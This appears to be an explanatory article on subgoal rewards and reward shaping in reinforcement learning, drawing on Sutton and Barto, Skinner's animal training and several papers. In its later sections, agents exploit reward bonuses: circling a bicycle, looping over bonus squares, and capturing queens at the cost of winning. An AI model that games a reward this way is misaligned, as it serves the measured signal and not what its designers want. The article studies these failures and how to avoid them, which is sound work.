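# Rewarding subgoals in reinforcement learning, and its effect on learning

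## Rewards, values and subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and whoever sets up the training decides what earns it. A designer who wants an agent to win at chess can reward it only for winning. However, an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long game may take a very long time to learn anything, so designers often also reward events along the way, such as capturing the opponent's queen. These extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also produce an agent that is good at capturing queens and worse at winning.

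### Policies, returns and kinds of reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that interact step by step. At each step the agent observes the current state (in chess, the position on the board) and chooses an action (a legal move). The environment responds with a new state and a reward. The opponent is part of the environment, so one step covers the agent's move and the opponent's reply. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or runs through a maze, and each episode starts afresh. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. It can be as simple as a lookup table, and it may involve chance, giving each action a probability.

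What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to the return if it comes on the fifth step, and less than 0.02 if it comes on the fortieth. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, so a reward adds the same amount whenever it comes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over everything that chance and the opponent might do.

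In this scheme, the designer can express a goal only through the rewards, and it is easy to leave something out. Sutton and Barto give an exercise about a robot in a maze. The designer gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds after a while that the robot is not getting any better at escaping. The designer wanted a quick escape, but escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of exactly 1. Either discounting or a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would fix this.

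It helps to distinguish what the designer wants from what the designer rewards. The *true goal* is what the designer wants, such as winning the game. An *outcome reward* is one the agent receives only for achieving the true goal, usually at the end of an episode. A *subgoal reward* is an additional reward for an intermediate event that is not the true goal. The *training reward* is all the reward the agent receives during training, both outcome and subgoal.

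Rewards also differ in how often they are informative. A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every time step, while a *dense* reward is informative on many. Sutton and Barto give the natural reward for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end, which is about as sparse as a reward can be. Designers add subgoal rewards mostly to make a sparse reward denser, but a dense reward need not contain any subgoals. For example, researchers who wanted a robot to walk have rewarded it on each time step in proportion to its forward motion, which is more or less the true goal.

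A reward can be nonzero on every step without being dense. Ibrahim (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing RL Applications*, gives the example of a reward of +10 for reaching the goal state and −1 for reaching any other state. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every action earns the same −1, so the reward doesn't distinguish better actions from worse ones. Ibrahim advises making a reward sparse enough to prevent trivial solutions and dense enough to help learning. This is sound advice, but it leaves the designer with the hard part, which is finding that balance.

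### What a queen is worth

The value of a state s, written v(s) = E[G | s], is the return G that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. Suppose that a win pays 1, anything else pays 0, and there is no discounting. Then the value of a chess position is the probability of winning from it. If the agent played a hundred games from that position and won sixty, that would suggest a value of about 0.6.

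A state's reward and value can differ widely. Almost every position in a chess game has a reward of zero, but some of those positions are nearly won and others nearly lost. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In the middle of a game the next reward is zero, so a position's value depends entirely on the values of later positions, and ultimately on the result. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of rewards. They add that an agent should nonetheless choose by value, looking for the states from which the most reward will follow, even if those states give no reward themselves. Values are harder to determine than rewards, because the environment provides rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate values and keep re-estimating them as it gains experience.

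Chess players say that a queen is worth nine pawns. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win, so the nine-pawn rule is a rough estimate of value. It summarizes many games in which the side a queen ahead usually won, and it has exceptions. A player who sees that taking the opponent's queen would allow checkmate in two moves plays something else, and nobody regards this as a loss.

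Now suppose the designer gives the agent a bonus for capturing the queen. The number that used to be an estimate is now a reward, and the agent keeps it even if it is checkmated two moves later. Without the bonus, an agent that overestimates positions with an extra queen will lose some of those games and lower its estimate. More experience won't correct an agent that receives the bonus in the same way, because it is right to learn that capturing the queen brings a reward.

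*Learning to Play Chess* describes KnightCap, a chess program that used piece values as estimates. KnightCap judged positions with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of board features, and began with every weight at zero except the piece values. It then learned from games on internet chess servers, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. This shows that a designer can give an agent the conventional wisdom about pieces as a starting point for learning without rewarding captures, though the result does not compare KnightCap with a program that received such rewards.

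The confusion between reward and value also has a formal definition, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call conflation. Let r be the reward that expresses the true goal, V* the value of each state under an optimal policy, and r̂ the reward that the designer actually uses. Then r̂ conflates reward and value if, after multiplication by some positive number and the addition of some constant,

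r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. With β = 0 the agent would receive the true reward. With β = 1 it receives the value of each state as if that were the reward, so that a promising position pays as such. (The rescaling is harmless in their setting, where tasks never end and policies compete on average reward per step.) A bonus for the queen is a cruder thing than this formula describes, since it pays for one kind of event and ignores everything else that makes a position promising. Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, and expect real rewards to resemble it only loosely.

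In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only to stay healthy. In either case, an assistant that treats eating vegetables as her goal will serve her well enough on most days. But if her goal is to stay healthy, the assistant will fail her when it could have found a healthier ice cream.

### The warning against rewarding subgoals

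Sutton and Barto warn designers not to use rewards to tell an agent what they already know about how to reach the goal. In their example, a chess agent should receive reward only for winning, not for taking the opponent's pieces or gaining control of the centre. If it were rewarded for these subgoals, it might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal, for instance by taking pieces even if it loses the game as a result.

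The argument has two premises: the agent maximises whatever the designer rewards, and it can achieve the subgoal without achieving the goal. If both hold, some policy may receive more training reward than another while winning fewer games. The argument shows only that this is possible, so the book says "might". How likely it is depends on the size of the bonus and on how often the game offers a capture that spoils a win.

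The book does not ask designers to throw their chess knowledge away. It recommends putting it into the initial policy or the initial estimate of value, and a later chapter gives a formula for doing so:

v̂(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

The function v₀ is the designer's guess at the value of each state, for example a count of the pieces. The list x(s) contains features of the state, and w contains one adjustable weight for each feature. If all the weights start at zero, the agent starts with the designer's guess. As it plays, learning adjusts the weights, which corrects the guess as far as the features allow. The agent is still rewarded only for winning, so this is a safer way to use prior knowledge, though Sutton and Barto add that it is not certain to make learning faster.

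That later chapter also repeats the warning more generally. An agent rewarded for reaching "way stations", a tempting approach when rewards are sparse, may not achieve the overall goal at all. But the next page reports that an agent with limited computing power, information or time to learn can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by learning to achieve a different one. The book's example is taste. Animals cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution equipped them to seek certain flavours. This works tolerably well, but can do harm where the food supply differs from the ancestral one.

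These passages can be reconciled. The warning concerns the policies that a training reward favours once the agent has become good at maximising it, while the exception concerns agents that will never become that good. Every real chess program is limited in some way, so the exception cannot be dismissed, but in chess it is narrow. Van Roy observes that chess is one of the few domains in which a designer can write down the right reward exactly: 1 for a winning state, −1 for a losing state, and 0 for all others. A bonus for the queen adds nothing to this description of what the designer wants, so its only justification is that it may help the agent to learn.

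### Where the word "shaping" comes from

Researchers who study *reward shaping* accept that justification. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the outcome reward to speed up learning. In the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora (2017) describes it as a technique inspired by animal training. He writes that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or loss in games or profit in finance, and that the designer supplements it with rewards for progress toward a good solution. His example of a problem that calls for this is chess, which Sutton and Barto also used in their warning.

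The animal training was the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. In his earlier experiments with rats and levers, an apparatus had delivered the food. He and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything that faintly resembled one, perhaps at first just looking at the ball, and then only responses that came closer and closer to a proper swipe. Within minutes the ball was bouncing off the walls of the box.

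The word itself first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", as Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, recounts. The article claimed that anyone could teach a dog tricks in this way, and the magazine *Look* took up the claim. Its writer brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up the wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall and gave Agnes a piece of meat whenever her head rose high enough, raising the requirement stripe by stripe. She was running up the wall within twenty minutes. (Peterson suspects that Skinner was lucky in the breed, since Dalmatians are notorious jumpers.)

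In this procedure the early rewards stop, a feature that is often lost when reinforcement learning borrows the idea. As Agnes improved, Skinner stopped rewarding head lifts that reached only the lower stripes, and by the end only the full performance earned any meat. In reward shaping as Wiewiora defines it, the designer adds extra rewards to the natural reward, and nothing in the definition requires the extra rewards ever to stop. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for capturing the queen may still get it after a million games.

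Sutton and Barto recommend shaping in Skinner's sense. The designer starts with a reward that is not sparse given what the agent can already do, and gradually changes it into the reward for the original problem. The designer can also start with easy versions of the task and make them harder as the agent learns. Shaping does not conflict with their warning, because the agent finishes its training on the reward the designer intended.

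The dispute is about permanent supplements to the reward. A bonus for reaching a subgoal can change which policy is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that additions of a certain form cannot.

### A position with two moves

A single chess position can illustrate the problem with numbers. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, including a draw. Rewards are not discounted, so a late win is worth as much as an early one. It is the agent's turn, and two of its possible moves are worth comparing.

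The agent can capture the opponent's queen, which earns it an immediate bonus of q and leads to a win with probability 0.6. Or it can play a quiet move, which captures nothing and earns nothing at the time but forces checkmate on the agent's fifth move, counting the quiet move as the first. The agent never captures the queen in this line, so it never receives the bonus.

With q = 0, the training reward is just the outcome reward. The capture then leads to a position with a value of 0.6 and the quiet move to one with a value of 1, so the quiet move is clearly right. A designer who wants to encourage captures has to pick a larger q. This bonus sets how much capturing a queen is worth relative to winning, so the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns doesn't help in choosing it.

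## Why subgoal rewards speed up learning

Designers reward subgoals because an agent with only a sparse outcome reward may hardly learn at all. It may play for a very long time without reaching the goal, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. When it succeeds, it still has to work out which of its many actions led to the success. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lists both difficulties, which researchers call exploration and credit assignment. Subgoal rewards help with both, but in different ways, and a theorem about one may not hold for the other.

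### Finding the goal

Suppose a task takes 20 steps. At each step the agent chooses between a right action and a wrong one, and a wrong one ends the episode. An untrained agent chooses at random, so it completes the task with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. Every other episode gives zero reward, including those where the agent got 19 steps right.

Now the designer adds a reward after every fifth step. An agent acting randomly completes the first five steps about once in 32 episodes. If it can then repeat those steps reliably, its search for the second reward starts at step six and takes about 32 more episodes. The task has four of these five-step stretches, so finding all four rewards this way takes about 128 episodes.

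The right actions are no more likely to come up by chance than they were before. The agent simply gets to keep what it has found, so the search times of the stretches add up instead of multiplying. Other spacings work out as follows:

| Reward after every | Episodes per stretch | Stretches | Episodes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 steps | 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 |
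| 5 steps | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| 2 steps | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 step | 2 | 20 | 40 |

A single subgoal at the halfway point reduces the number of episodes needed from a million to two thousand. But rewarding every step is no better than rewarding every second step.

The speedup does not depend heavily on the assumption that the agent repeats learned stretches reliably. Most agents keep making some random moves to explore. If each learned step goes right only 95% of the time, the agent gets through the first 15 steps in 46% of episodes, and the last stretch takes about 69 episodes instead of 32.

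The example is harsh because a single error ends the episode. In a corridor of 60 squares where the agent can only step left or right, wandering randomly from one end to the other takes about 3,500 steps on average, which is slow for a 59-step walk but feasible. Other layouts are much worse. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) cites a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learning, a common method that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state, and updates it after every step. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the agent instead receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, the number of steps it needs grows at most with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

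The step penalty in Ibrahim's example does offer some guidance to an agent whose value estimates start at zero, which is surprising because it seemed to offer none. The estimate for each action the agent tries falls below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent keeps moving on to new ones. A designer can therefore use a step penalty to get some of the help with exploration that subgoal rewards give, without naming any subgoals.

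### Tracing a reward back to earlier moves

Credit assignment is easiest to see in value iteration, a planning method for an agent that already knows the rules of its world and so has no need to explore. The planner gives every state a value of zero and then improves the values in sweeps. In each sweep it recalculates the value of every state s from the values of the states that one action can reach:

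V_new(s) = the largest, over all actions, of [reward + γ · V_old(next state)]

Suppose the start of a corridor is eight steps from the goal, the outcome reward is 1, and γ = 0.9. The first sweep changes only the square next to the goal, which gets a value of 1. The second sweep gives the square behind it a value of 0.9, and the third gives the next one 0.81. Values spread back one step per sweep, so the start gets its value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in the eighth sweep. Until then, every move from the start looks equally good.

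An agent that learns from experience is worse off, since it updates only the states it visits. In the 20-step task, the first success changes a single Q-value, that of the last action. For the second-to-last action to gain a positive estimate, the agent has to get as far as the last step again, which takes about 2¹⁹ further episodes. The action before that takes 2¹⁸, and so on back to the start. The total is about 2.1 million episodes with the outcome reward alone, and 248 with a reward every five steps. In this task, then, credit assignment roughly doubles the learning time, and exploration accounts for nearly all of the difference that the subgoals make. (Methods that pass a reward back over several steps at once lose less time here.)

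### Subgoals that pay only once

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculated how many sweeps subgoal rewards save. They assume that every subgoal is one-time, meaning the agent can reach each rewarded state at most once per episode. Many tasks have such subgoals. In Pacman, the agent cannot eat the same food pellet twice, and in a maze with locked doors, it cannot pick up a key it already has.

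In the simplest case, every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order. Learning speed can then be measured by how many sweeps value iteration needs before a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated return, leads from the start to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, this number is the distance from the start to the goal. With subgoal rewards, it is the longest distance between neighboring points in the sequence of start, subgoals and goal. For example, in a four-by-four grid with some walls, where the goal is eight steps from the start and the longest gap is three steps, subgoal rewards reduce the number of sweeps from eight to three.

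After three sweeps, the value of the starting square reflects the first subgoal but not yet the goal, so the agent goes to the first subgoal. It cannot collect that bonus again, so the highest values within reach now lie towards the second subgoal, and so on to the end. This argument depends on each bonus being available only once. If the agent could collect the first bonus again, the values around it would still be high, and the agent might go back. With a single chain of subgoals, the agent also takes the shortest path, as it would with the outcome reward alone.

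Value iteration assumes the rules are already known, so the theorem applies only to credit assignment. Zhai and colleagues ran their experiments with learning agents, which also have to explore. One agent learned to play Pacman by Q-learning, with a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. The table shows the share of test games it won after different amounts of training.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per move survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
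|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Rewarding pellets made a very large difference after 1,000 episodes, but a difference of only about two percentage points after 2,500. An agent without pellet rewards caught up within the next 500 episodes, so the rewards mostly sped up learning.

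In the third row, eating a single pellet earns the same reward as winning the game. This did no visible harm, probably because the agent wins by eating all the pellets, so it must collect every bonus to win. Capturing the queen in chess is a different kind of subgoal, because a player can win without doing it.

The survival reward in the last row ruined the agent's play. This reward is repeatable, since the agent receives it on every move, and winning stops it by ending the game. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it.

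Zhai and colleagues also tested their agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The first was a seven-by-seven maze with a single path to the exit. Every agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the exit, and agents with subgoal rewards also received 1 for each marked square along the way. They trained 100 agents with subgoal rewards and 100 without. After 18 episodes, 59 of the agents with subgoal rewards reached the exit, compared with 6 of those without. After 36 episodes, the counts were 100 and 10. The second world, 3-Door, had three routes to the goal, all blocked by locked doors, and the subgoal rewards were 2 for each key picked up and each door opened. After 40 episodes, 90 of the agents with subgoal rewards succeeded, compared with 3 of those without. After 160 episodes, all of the agents with subgoal rewards succeeded, compared with 74 of those without. They found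 the same pattern with three deep reinforcement learning methods (DQN, A2C and PPO), which use a neural network where plain Q-learning uses a table.

### Longer routes and endless loops

When there are several routes to the goal, subgoal rewards may speed up learning but lead to a worse route. With few sweeps, or with an outcome reward not much larger than the bonuses, the greedy policy goes to the nearest subgoal, then to the next nearest, and so on until it reaches the goal.

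Zhai and colleagues measured the effect in a world called 4-Door. The shortest route to the goal takes 12 steps and has the fewest doors. A longer route takes 24 steps and has more keys and doors, each of which again earns a reward of 2. With an outcome reward of 1,000, the agents took 12.2 steps on average after 3,150 episodes. With an outcome reward of 10, all 100 agents took 24 steps.

The discount factor was 0.9, so reaching the goal on step 24 instead of step 12 multiplies the outcome reward by 0.089 instead of 0.314. This delay reduces the discounted outcome reward by about 225 if the outcome reward is 1,000, but only by about 2.3 if it is 10. The longer route earns an extra 8 in bonuses before discounting, which is enough to give it the higher return when the outcome reward is 10 but not when it is 1,000.

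Success rates alone would not have shown this, because by episode 350 every agent was reaching the goal under both rewards. After that, the agents with the small outcome reward slowed from 22.7 steps to 24 as they learned to collect the remaining bonuses. The agents with the large outcome reward also began with long routes, and still averaged 19.4 steps after 750 episodes. The larger reward therefore gave agents a reason to abandon the detour later in training, but did not prevent it at first.

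If the agent can collect a subgoal reward repeatedly, it may never reach the goal. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the goal pays 10 and an intermediate square pays 100 every time the agent enters it. The agent can re-enter the square by walking into the wall beside it. With γ = 0.9, doing this forever is worth 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000, so the agent keeps doing it, and more sweeps don't change this policy. They advise designers to keep repeatable rewards small relative to the outcome reward.

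The theorems cover only deterministic worlds, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and they assume that all the bonuses are equal and that there are no penalties. For tasks with several routes, their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and agents in the experiments succeeded under broader ones. The paper lists games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II as tasks with one-time subgoals, but says its results may not apply directly to these games. Apart from Pacman, the experiments used grids of at most nine by nine squares in which the agent could see everything. The theory does not cover chess, because the agent cannot predict its opponent's replies.

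### How soon the agent can tell good actions from bad

An older theory allows for chance. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) argued that shaping works by shortening what he called the reward horizon. Roughly, a task has a reward horizon of H if an agent that chooses well for the next H steps, ignoring everything after them, also makes a good first move for the task as a whole. This must hold in every state that some near-optimal policy visits. With a horizon of 1, the immediate reward is enough to identify a good action. In a game that rewards only the final result, the agent may have to play almost to the end before the rewards distinguish a good move from a bad one.

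Laud analysed a simple learning algorithm that makes use of this. From each state, it tries every possible course of action over the next H steps until it can confidently choose one, then moves on to the states that this choice leads to. The number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on the total number of states, because the algorithm can ignore regions that a good policy never visits. The number depends heavily on H and grows exponentially with it in the worst case, but more slowly in many tasks. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions, at most 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H moves, which is 5 squares when H is 1 and 221 when H is 10.

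Subgoals shorten the horizon by dividing the task into pieces. Laud proved that the horizon can be as short as n steps if the designer gives subgoals their true values and all other states low values, and the agent keeps reaching subgoals after n steps. This horizon is similar to the longest gap in Zhai and colleagues' result, but Laud's result holds in stochastic environments and allows some error where subgoals are unevenly spread. Because the true values are hard for a designer to know, Laud also showed that rough values are enough if good states to reach after n steps have high values and states that only bad actions lead to have low ones.

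Laud tested the link between horizon and learning speed on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, at least 198 moves away. Its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Laud built shaping rewards that gave accurate feedback only every H moves, and varied this horizon, H, from 1 to 198. From 1 to 10, every increase in H slowed learning. At 198, the agent learned about as slowly as without any shaping. The learning curves cross in places for horizons between 100 and 150, where the edges of the grid begin to limit how many new squares a longer horizon takes in. Laud built the rewards from the exact values of many squares, which a designer would not have for an unsolved task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the horizon governs learning speed, but weaker evidence that designers can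 shorten the horizon.

Laud also points out that a short horizon is not useful by itself. A designer could attach a huge reward to a random action, and the agent would learn very quickly to take it, with a horizon of 1. The shaping rewards have to give the agent information about the original task earlier, so that what looks best over the next few steps is also best for the true goal.

### Ruling out places that aren't worth exploring

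Laud's algorithm saves time by leaving most of the state space unexplored. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) centres its theory on this saving. Gupta and colleagues observe that earlier analyses of shaping were mostly experiments or proofs that it preserves the best policy, and that neither explains why practitioners so often prefer hand-made rewards to well-understood exploration methods. They argue that even the best general method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. A designer who knows roughly where the goal is can spare the agent many of these visits.

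In one illustration, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side. Without hints, it explores both halves, but with good reward shaping it can skip the wrong half entirely.

To turn this into a theorem, they gave the agent an estimate Ṽ of the value of each state, and assumed that the true optimal value V* is never more than β times the estimate:

V*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s)

The smaller β is, the more accurate the estimate. Gupta and colleagues then modified UCBVI, an existing algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the estimated return of every action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, so rarely tried actions look attractive until experience shows otherwise. They scaled the bonus by Ṽ, so that the agent stops exploring unpromising states sooner, and capped the estimated value of each state at β · Ṽ.

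The cap lets the agent skip exploring whole regions. Suppose going left has a true value of 0.5, and β · Ṽ is at most 0.3 for every state the agent can reach by going right. The optimistic estimate for going left is very unlikely to fall below 0.5. The estimate for going right starts high because of its bonus, but falls towards 0.3 after a few tries. From then on the agent goes left, and it never explores the states it can reach only by going right.

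The theorem is about regret, the total return the agent loses over all its episodes by not playing optimally from the start. The largest part of the regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes and depends only on the states that Ṽ could not rule out. The part due to the excluded states grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of that number. If the hint excludes no states, the guarantee is about the same as for ordinary UCBVI.

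In simulated mazes, the gain from shaping depended on the layout. It was large in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and one side was irrelevant, and much smaller in a single corridor, where there was no irrelevant area to rule out. Moderately inaccurate estimates (β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, while very inaccurate ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where errors along one of the few paths to the goal delayed the agent.

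These results do not automatically apply to a bonus for capturing the queen, because Gupta and colleagues did not add Ṽ to the agent's reward. They used it to decide where to explore and to limit how high an estimate could go, and Ṽ's influence on exploration faded as the agent gathered experience. Their method is closer to Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the value estimates. Their results confirm that knowledge about subgoals can save a great deal of exploration, but not that rewarding subgoals is the best way to use that knowledge.

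### Why rewards should rise towards the goal

Zhai and colleagues gave every subgoal the same bonus. Sowerby and colleagues studied bonuses that differ. They started from the observation that many reward functions can lead to the same best policy but differ greatly in how fast an agent learns it. On a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, they randomly generated about ten million reward functions. Roughly 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and Q-learning found this policy much faster under some than under others.

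They measured two properties that might account for the difference. The first is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the gap is tiny, small errors in the agent's estimates can make it choose the wrong action. The second, which they call the subjective discount, is the lowest value to which one can reduce the environment's discount factor while keeping the intended policy optimal. A reward with a low subjective discount would guide even a very short-sighted agent correctly. This is similar to Laud's short reward horizon, and on the small grid, agents tended to learn quickly from rewards with a low subjective discount.

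They then tested subgoals in the corridor of 60 squares, with a discount factor of 0.95. The first version had no subgoals, and the agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 on all other squares. In the second, every third square was a subgoal with a reward of −0.7. In the third, the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, with the amounts chosen by an optimisation program. The agent learned significantly faster with the increasing rewards than with the equal ones, which were even worse than having no subgoals.

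With equal subgoal rewards, an agent does better in the short run by stepping back and forth over a single subgoal than by walking towards the goal. Stepping back and forth brings penalties of 1 and 0.7 in turn, an average of 0.85 per step, while walking towards the goal brings penalties of 1, 1 and 0.7, an average of 0.9. Walking on is better overall only because the penalties stop at the goal, which may be more than 50 steps away. The equal rewards therefore had a subjective discount of about 0.95, so the agent could not be short-sighted. With rising rewards, the subjective discount was 0.82. When the next subgoal's reward is larger than the last one's, the agent has a reason to go on that doesn't depend on the distant goal, and the increase makes up for the discounting of rewards a few steps away.

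The advice to let rewards rise applies most clearly to subgoals the agent can revisit, like these. One-time subgoals give the agent no incentive to turn back, and Zhai and colleagues got large gains from equal bonuses. The experiment was also small, with one corridor and a simple learning method, and the optimisation program had to be given the intended policy in advance.

Sowerby and colleagues then gave every square its own reward. One such reward, again from the optimisation program, had a subjective discount of only 0.21. Its intermediate rewards were all negative, so that the agent would not prefer them to the goal. The agent learned much more slowly from another reward that was just as dense but had an action gap close to zero, so making a reward denser does not guarantee faster learning.

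### Choosing the subgoals

All of this assumes that the designer already has a list of subgoals. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) studies how to choose them for agents that learn subgoals one after another and build later ones on earlier ones. Many of the subgoals such an agent could learn don't lead to the final one. If the agent ignores this, the amount of training it needs grows at least with the square of the number of subgoals. Training only on subgoals that lead to the final one reduces this growth to the square of the logarithm of that number, under the paper's assumptions about how subgoals depend on one another. This adds to the theory of Zhai and colleagues, in which every subgoal lies on some route to the goal.

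*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) proposes RSIQL, a method for finding subgoals when an agent learns only from recorded runs. RSIQL takes the state a fixed number of steps further along a run and rewards it only if a value estimate indicates progress towards the goal. The method trains that estimate beforehand and never updates it with the added rewards, because they would raise the same estimates it uses to choose which states to reward.

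Sensible subgoals may not be enough on their own. *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a model called Jev in MiniGrid, the same collection of grid worlds that Zhai and colleagues used. Jev picked the agent's next subgoal from a list of candidates, such as obtaining a key or opening a door, and this produced no gains. Jev's choices steered the agent but did not add to its reward, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, in which agents earned a bonus for keys and doors and learned several times faster.

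## When a subgoal reward changes the best policy

### The price of a queen

In the chess position with two moves, capturing the queen earns the bonus q and then wins with probability 0.6, so its expected return is q + 0.6. The quiet move forces checkmate and returns 1. The capture is therefore the optimal move under the training reward when q is above 0.4. At q = 0.3, the capture has an expected return of 0.9 and the agent still plays the quiet move, but at q = 0.5 the expected return is 1.1, so the agent takes the queen even though this lowers its chance of winning from 1 to 0.6.

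Other pairs of moves work the same way. Suppose one move captures the queen and wins with probability p, while another captures nothing and wins with a higher probability p′. The agent prefers the capture whenever q is greater than p′ − p. The bonus therefore fixes an exchange rate: to capture one queen, the agent will give up any amount of winning probability smaller than q. (The rate also depends on how the designer scores the result. If a loss pays −1 instead of 0, a win is worth 2 more than a loss, and a bonus of q trades for only q/2 in winning probability, leaving draws aside.)

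If both moves eventually led to the capture of the queen, both would earn the bonus, so it would not affect the choice between them. Pellet rewards in Pacman cancel out in the same way, because every winning game collects all the pellets. A bonus can change the best policy when one line of play earns more of it than another, and this difference can grow if the agent can collect the bonus more than once.

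A bonus for capturing queens can change the best policy in chess. Each side starts with one queen, but a pawn that reaches the far end of the board can become another, so an opponent with eight pawns could in principle have nine queens over a game. An agent that earns a bonus for each one it captures has a reason to let this happen. Suppose a win is worth 1 and each captured queen earns q = 0.1. A certain win with one captured queen returns 1.1. Capturing nine queens and then winning with probability w returns 0.9 + w on average, which is higher whenever w is above 0.2. If q is above 0.125, capturing nine queens with no chance of winning returns more than a certain win with one captured queen. A competent opponent would not give up nine queens, but a weak one might, and the agent learns against whatever opponent the designer provides.

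A short calculation limits the damage. Let P be the probability that a policy wins and n the number of bonuses it collects in an average game, so that its training return is P + qn. Suppose policy A has the highest training return and policy B has the best winning chances. Then

P_A + q·n_A ≥ P_B + q·n_B, and so P_B − P_A ≤ q·(n_A − n_B).

If each bonus is worth q, the agent loses at most q in winning probability for each extra bonus it collects. In chess there are at most nine queens to capture, so a bonus of 0.001 per queen lowers the winning probability by less than one percentage point. But if the agent can collect bonuses without limit and rewards are not discounted, this bound is also unlimited, and no bonus is small enough to be safe. Discounting limits the total bonus, since receiving q on every step forever is worth q/(1 − γ), which is 10q with γ = 0.9 and 100q with γ = 0.99.

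### Detours, loops and postponed endings

Subgoal rewards change the best policy in three common ways. In a *detour*, the agent takes a worse route to the goal to collect a bonus, so it arrives later or is less likely to arrive. Examples are taking the queen and the longer routes that Zhai and colleagues' agents took past extra doors. In a *loop*, the agent keeps returning to the same place to collect the same bonus. In a *postponed ending*, the agent could finish but delays because finishing would stop the bonuses. Loops usually postpone the ending too, but an agent can also postpone it without looping, as the Pacman agent with the survival reward did by dodging the ghost.

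The oldest well-known loop involved a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On half of each circle it was approaching the goal and earned reward, and the other half cost it nothing. (Marklund and colleagues place the circles around the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own description puts them around the start.)

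A presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates this with four states in a row and the goal at the end. Every move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move forward. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Going straight to the goal earns a little over 100 in total. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than that, and it earns even more by never stopping. Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move back would remove this gain, and potential-based shaping generalizes this idea.

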